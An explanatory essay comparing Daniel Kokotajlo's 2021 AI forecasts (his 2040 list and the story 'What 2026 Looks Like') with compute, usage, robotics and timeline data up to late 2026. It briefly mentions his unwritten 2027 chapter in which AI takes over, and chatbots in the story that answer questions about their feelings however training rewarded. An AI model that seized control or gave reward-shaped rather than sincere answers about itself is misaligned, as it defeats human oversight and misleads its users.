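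It is debatable whether Plan A satisfies the condition in Kokotajlo's 2021 question. Kokotajlo's "business as usual" required both that AI didn't take off and that the old trends continued. Plan A has no superintelligence or intelligence explosion before 2040, but AI does most of the work and ordinary economic trends no longer hold.

The scenario also includes an alternative, Plan S, in which governments almost completely stop AI progress for an unspecified time. They ban AI research, which becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress becomes at least ten times slower. The economy would grow much more slowly than under Plan A, so this 2040 could look more like Kokotajlo's list. But the reviewer doubted that a taboo would be enough and expected governments to need intrusive surveillance, which is not on the list.

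Kokotajlo and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. As with a great war, the chance is higher if we know there was no singularity. People who accept that condition can still disagree about what 2040 would look like, because they disagree about why there might be no singularity. Someone who expects AI progress to stall on its own will mostly imagine a quiet 2040, while someone who thinks only governments or a catastrophe could stop AI will imagine a much stranger one.

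### What the forecast is still good for

A conditional forecast can still be useful to someone whose decision matters mainly if the condition holds. Someone saving for retirement, for example, should ask what retirement will cost in a future without a singularity, because their savings probably won't matter much if a singularity makes everyone fabulously rich or kills everyone. The chance of a future without one affects how much they should save, but they can't plan for that future without some idea of what it would be like.

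Governments have to plan for several futures at once. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test whether a policy would work in each. The same test helps to sort the predictions in Kokotajlo's thread. Self-driving cars might be common after a deal between governments but still out of reach after an AI winter. A pensions ministry could rely on the forecast of an ageing population in either case, though under Plan A it couldn't count on taxing wages to pay for the pensions.

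## How does the 2040 list compare with "What 2026 Looks Like" and with events so far?

Kokotajlo made almost the same prediction twice in 2021, with dates 14 years apart. In the 2040 list, which he posted in May, all the apps people were imagining for GPT-3 finally work, after two decades and with bigger models. In "What 2026 Looks Like", which he posted in August, those apps work in 2026, and "it just took bigger and more advanced models".

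### How Kokotajlo wrote the story

Kokotajlo wrote the story for the Vignettes Workshop, which he and Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran online on 25 and 26 June 2021. Participants didn't need literary talent or even realistic views. They were to revise their stories after each round of criticism, and AI Impacts' announcement included sample criticisms, such as asking whether the US government wouldn't do something at that point.

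Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" one year at a time, starting with 2022 and assuming each year's events had happened before writing the next. He had to make up many details, and when he noticed something implausible but couldn't think of anything better, he left it in. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

Kokotajlo wrote that most Americans in 2024 would get their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. After Grace pointed out that many people over 40 get theirs from television, radio and print, he added a note to the text accepting that he had probably exaggerated.

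The list needed much less of this work. Its entries have no order, and each only has to be true by 2040, so Kokotajlo never had to decide what would come first or how people would respond to it. He also assumed no singularity when writing the list, whereas the story was his best guess. He intended to continue the story until it reached a singularity, extinction or utopia.

In the story, companies spend 2022 training models on images and video as well as text, and turn them into chatbots that are fun but erratic. By 2023 the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn that back within a year or so. Most of the new apps don't work. In 2024 nobody trains a much bigger model, and the excitement fades.

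By 2025 in the story, companies care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer. They arrange model calls in what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies, where each call does part of a job and passes its work to the next. One such system plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. In 2026, the same technology produces useful AI assistants, a stock market boom and a new chip shortage.

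The story's politics are much gloomier. Campaigns and governments use AI to find out which messages change people's minds, and by 2026 the internet has split into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Chatbots get questions about their own feelings millions of times a day. They give whatever answers their training rewarded, and nobody can show whether the answers are sincere.

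### The two forecasts and the world of 2026

The story has no forecasts for energy prices, rockets or household robots, so the last three rows compare only the list with events.

| | 2040 list | 2026 story | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps imagined for GPT-3 | Working by 2040 | Working in 2026 | AI assistants have arrived |
| Chatbot users | A billion a day | Hundreds of millions, regularly | Over 1.2 billion a week for ChatGPT alone |
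| Largest training run | 100,000 times GPT-3, or about 3 × 10²⁸ operations | 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 | About 5 × 10²⁶, the largest known |
| Cost of computing | 100 times lower than in 2021 | 10 times lower in 2025 than in 2020 | About 6 times lower than in 2021, if the earlier trend held |
| Self-driving cars | All cars, though he had doubts | Not coming soon, as of 2023 | Driverless taxis in some cities |
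| World GDP | A bit less than twice its 2021 level | No faster growth from AI yet | Growth of about 3% a year up to 2025 |
| Energy price | 10 times lower | – | Little change for US industry up to 2025, after inflation |
| Cargo to low orbit | About $50 a kilogram | – | SpaceX's standard launch price is higher than in 2021 |
| Household robots | Under $50,000 | – | One on offer for $20,000, with remote human help |

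Of the items on the 2040 list, training compute is the furthest ahead of schedule. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. That run was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. At a steady growth rate that reached 100,000 times GPT-3 in 2040, training compute would be only about 28 times GPT-3 by late 2026.

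The largest training run would have to grow another 63-fold to reach the list's figure. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would get there in about two and a half years, by early 2028. Even if compute only doubled each year, the largest run would reach the figure in 2031.

But growth in the largest runs may have slowed. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no company had used more compute on a single run than OpenAI did on GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They stressed that they were very uncertain, because companies keep these numbers secret. Their guess conflicts with Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

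Large training budgets have also come early. Kokotajlo expected a billion-dollar training run by 2040. If computing became about five times cheaper by 2025, as the usual trend implies, a run 1,600 times as large as GPT-3's would cost between $0.6 billion and $1.5 billion, depending on the estimate of GPT-3's own cost. An AI winter could still come before 2040, but it would start from a much higher level than the reader who predicted one imagined.

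Kokotajlo's list has a billion people talking to chatbots every day, and actual use has come close to that figure and may have passed it. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December, more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week and over 100 million paid for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report. However, the weekly total includes people who don't use ChatGPT every day.

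The story was too optimistic about hardware. In it, computing becomes ten times cheaper between 2020 and 2025, about twice the improvement expected from the usual trend. Better methods also cut the compute needed for training tenfold. Together, these changes reduce the cost of a billion-dollar training run in 2020 to ten million dollars. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. Part of that fall comes from software, so it doesn't show that chips are ahead of Kokotajlo's schedule.

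Energy and launch prices are behind the list's pace. If they were falling at a steady rate toward its 2040 figures, energy would now cost about half what it did in 2021, and launching a kilogram to orbit would cost about $420. After inflation, American industrial customers paid roughly the same for electricity in 2025 as in 2021. SpaceX has raised the standard price of a Falcon 9 launch since 2021. Its much larger Starship, on which Kokotajlo's $50 figure depends, was still making test flights at the end of 2025. A working Starship could still lower launch prices quickly enough to catch up.

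Household robots are harder to judge. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid home robot at $20,000, well under Kokotajlo's price limit. The company planned to have a person remotely guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do by itself. Kokotajlo presumably meant a robot that could load a dishwasher without such help. The remote guidance closely resembles the hidden labour in the thread's longest story.

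Self-driving cars have advanced further than in the story but are still far from what the 2040 list describes. In the story's 2023, they don't seem to be coming soon, and the most popular explanation is that current AI can't handle the complexity of the real world. By 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Whether the AI-winter reader should take this as the promised sign that AGI is near depends on whether taxis limited to certain areas count.

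### The unwritten 2027 chapter

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Kokotajlo reviewed the story and explained much of the gap between his two dates. When he wrote the story, his median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI was about 2029. In his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over, and he expected a singularity between 2027 and 2029. He stopped at 2026 because he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about, and he wanted to publish the rest first.

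Kokotajlo thought that many readers who expected advanced AI to take 20 years or more found the story about right, without noticing that its events would be strong evidence that something drastic was about to happen. He challenged them to name an ability that AI would need to speed up AI research or take over, and that the AIs in the story didn't already have in at least a weak but rapidly improving form.

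In the story, the apps are therefore part of rapid progress that leads to takeover a year later, while in the list they are close to the most that AI achieves by 2040. If the list had them working in 2026, Kokotajlo would have had to explain what held AI back for the next 14 years. Making progress slow from the start avoided that problem.

The no-singularity condition alone is enough to push the apps back, because it makes it more likely that AI turned out to be harder than expected. Kokotajlo already doubted that condition in May. He could still have changed his mind between May and August, since he thought writing stories was a good way to find out that something was more or less plausible than it had seemed.

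Readers who liked the story could also reasonably have objected that AI assistants can book travel and write code without being a year away from taking over. Kokotajlo challenges these readers to say what such assistants would still lack. One possible answer is reliability, the problem that the AI-winter reader described. Even in the story, the AIs of 2024 do impressive things but can't do most tasks properly all the time.

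### How well the story did

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (February 2025) graded 35 predictions for the first three years and found 19 totally correct.

| | Totally correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Totally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three years | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The totals printed in the post are 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

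The share of totally correct predictions falls from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. That is normal for a story in which each year builds on the last, because early mistakes affect everything after them. The grader found specific technical claims more accurate than claims about society, and thought Kokotajlo had generally been too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

These grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who later worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. Some of the predictions are also vague, including one that "the hype is building" in 2022. The grader compared Kokotajlo's average correctness score of 1.43 out of 2 with the 0.82 that an earlier study gave Isaac Asimov. (The yearly figures in the table give 1.34 for Kokotajlo.) But Asimov's predictions were about events 36 years ahead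 on average, while these covered at most about three years.

One of the predictions that most impressed the grader was that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimates support this, since the first model they put above 10²⁶ was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The grader also praised the prediction that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024 than the year before. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk, disagreed, saying that companies had trained some bigger models that year. Any pause was short, since Grok 4 used ten times the story's figure.

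In the interview, Kokotajlo was happiest with his forecast of AI agents. He had reasoned that a model that predicts text could be trained to produce it, then to write notes to itself while working out an answer, and then to work with other models on longer tasks. He got the order of these steps right and their timing roughly right, though he said he was lucky to get the exact years. He also thought he had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. The 2025 grader had noted a related mistake: the story predicted that growth in chatbot users would slow in 2024 because most people who wanted a chatbot already had one.

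Kokotajlo was wrong about how companies would develop agents. In the story, they train language models to play large numbers of games, and Diplomacy provides the breakthrough, but real companies trained agents on maths, coding and web research. An AI called Cicero did play Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than in the story, though Kokotajlo recalled that it matched humans only when they didn't know they were playing against an AI. He had also expected assistants to play video games with their users. He now thinks he should have done a rough calculation, because processing the images is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue. The same costs might delay the video games on the 2040 list.

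The story was also wrong about chip factories. In it, the chip shortage eases in 2024 because companies have had time to build new factories. Collier pointed out that nearly all the new factories were late and that the shortage had got worse. She suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth. He said he hadn't predicted robots everywhere and had predicted that there would be no self-driving cars.

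The 2040 list gives Collier's suggestion some support, since energy and launch prices are behind schedule while training compute and chatbots are far ahead. Driverless taxis count against it, because Kokotajlo was too pessimistic about them.

Kokotajlo said he had basically missed on propaganda. In the story, the internet visibly splits into four, and one part is a Christian network built by Mormons, with its own email and payment systems. Instead, Musk bought Twitter, and many left-wing users stayed. Kokotajlo suggested that technology companies had stopped trying to steer political debate as openly as they did in 2021, which removed the reason for a backlash. He was still unsure how much hidden AI propaganda there is, because the people running it don't publish their results. That makes the prediction hard to mark completely wrong, but the visible four-way split is a poor match for 2026.

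Collier found the overall record good enough to make her nervous about *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo said the record should change her mind by "certainly not zero, but not infinite either", because the later scenario involves more technological changes, including an intelligence explosion. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026.

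### Kokotajlo's timelines since 2021

Kokotajlo reviewed the 2040 list too, about 18 months after posting it. He thought the predictions held up fairly well but were hard to judge so early, especially since they depended on an unlikely condition, that there would be no singularity. The war in Ukraine had made his military forecasts more plausible by showing how important drones were. But a future without a singularity looked less and less likely, and he came back to the post now and then, "wistfully fantasizing about a world that might have been".

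His timelines have moved in both directions. They had shortened somewhat by the time he reviewed the 2026 story, and they lengthened during 2025. Early in 2026, his median date for an automated coder was late 2029. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By April he had moved the date to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

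A bigger change came in November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group. The post also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

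Their main reason was that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI's contribution alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

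METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But the forecast rests only partly on AI speeding up its own development. When Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of progress with no further acceleration, they still got a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Another simple method, based on how much faster staff say AI makes their work, gave mid-2028. All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.
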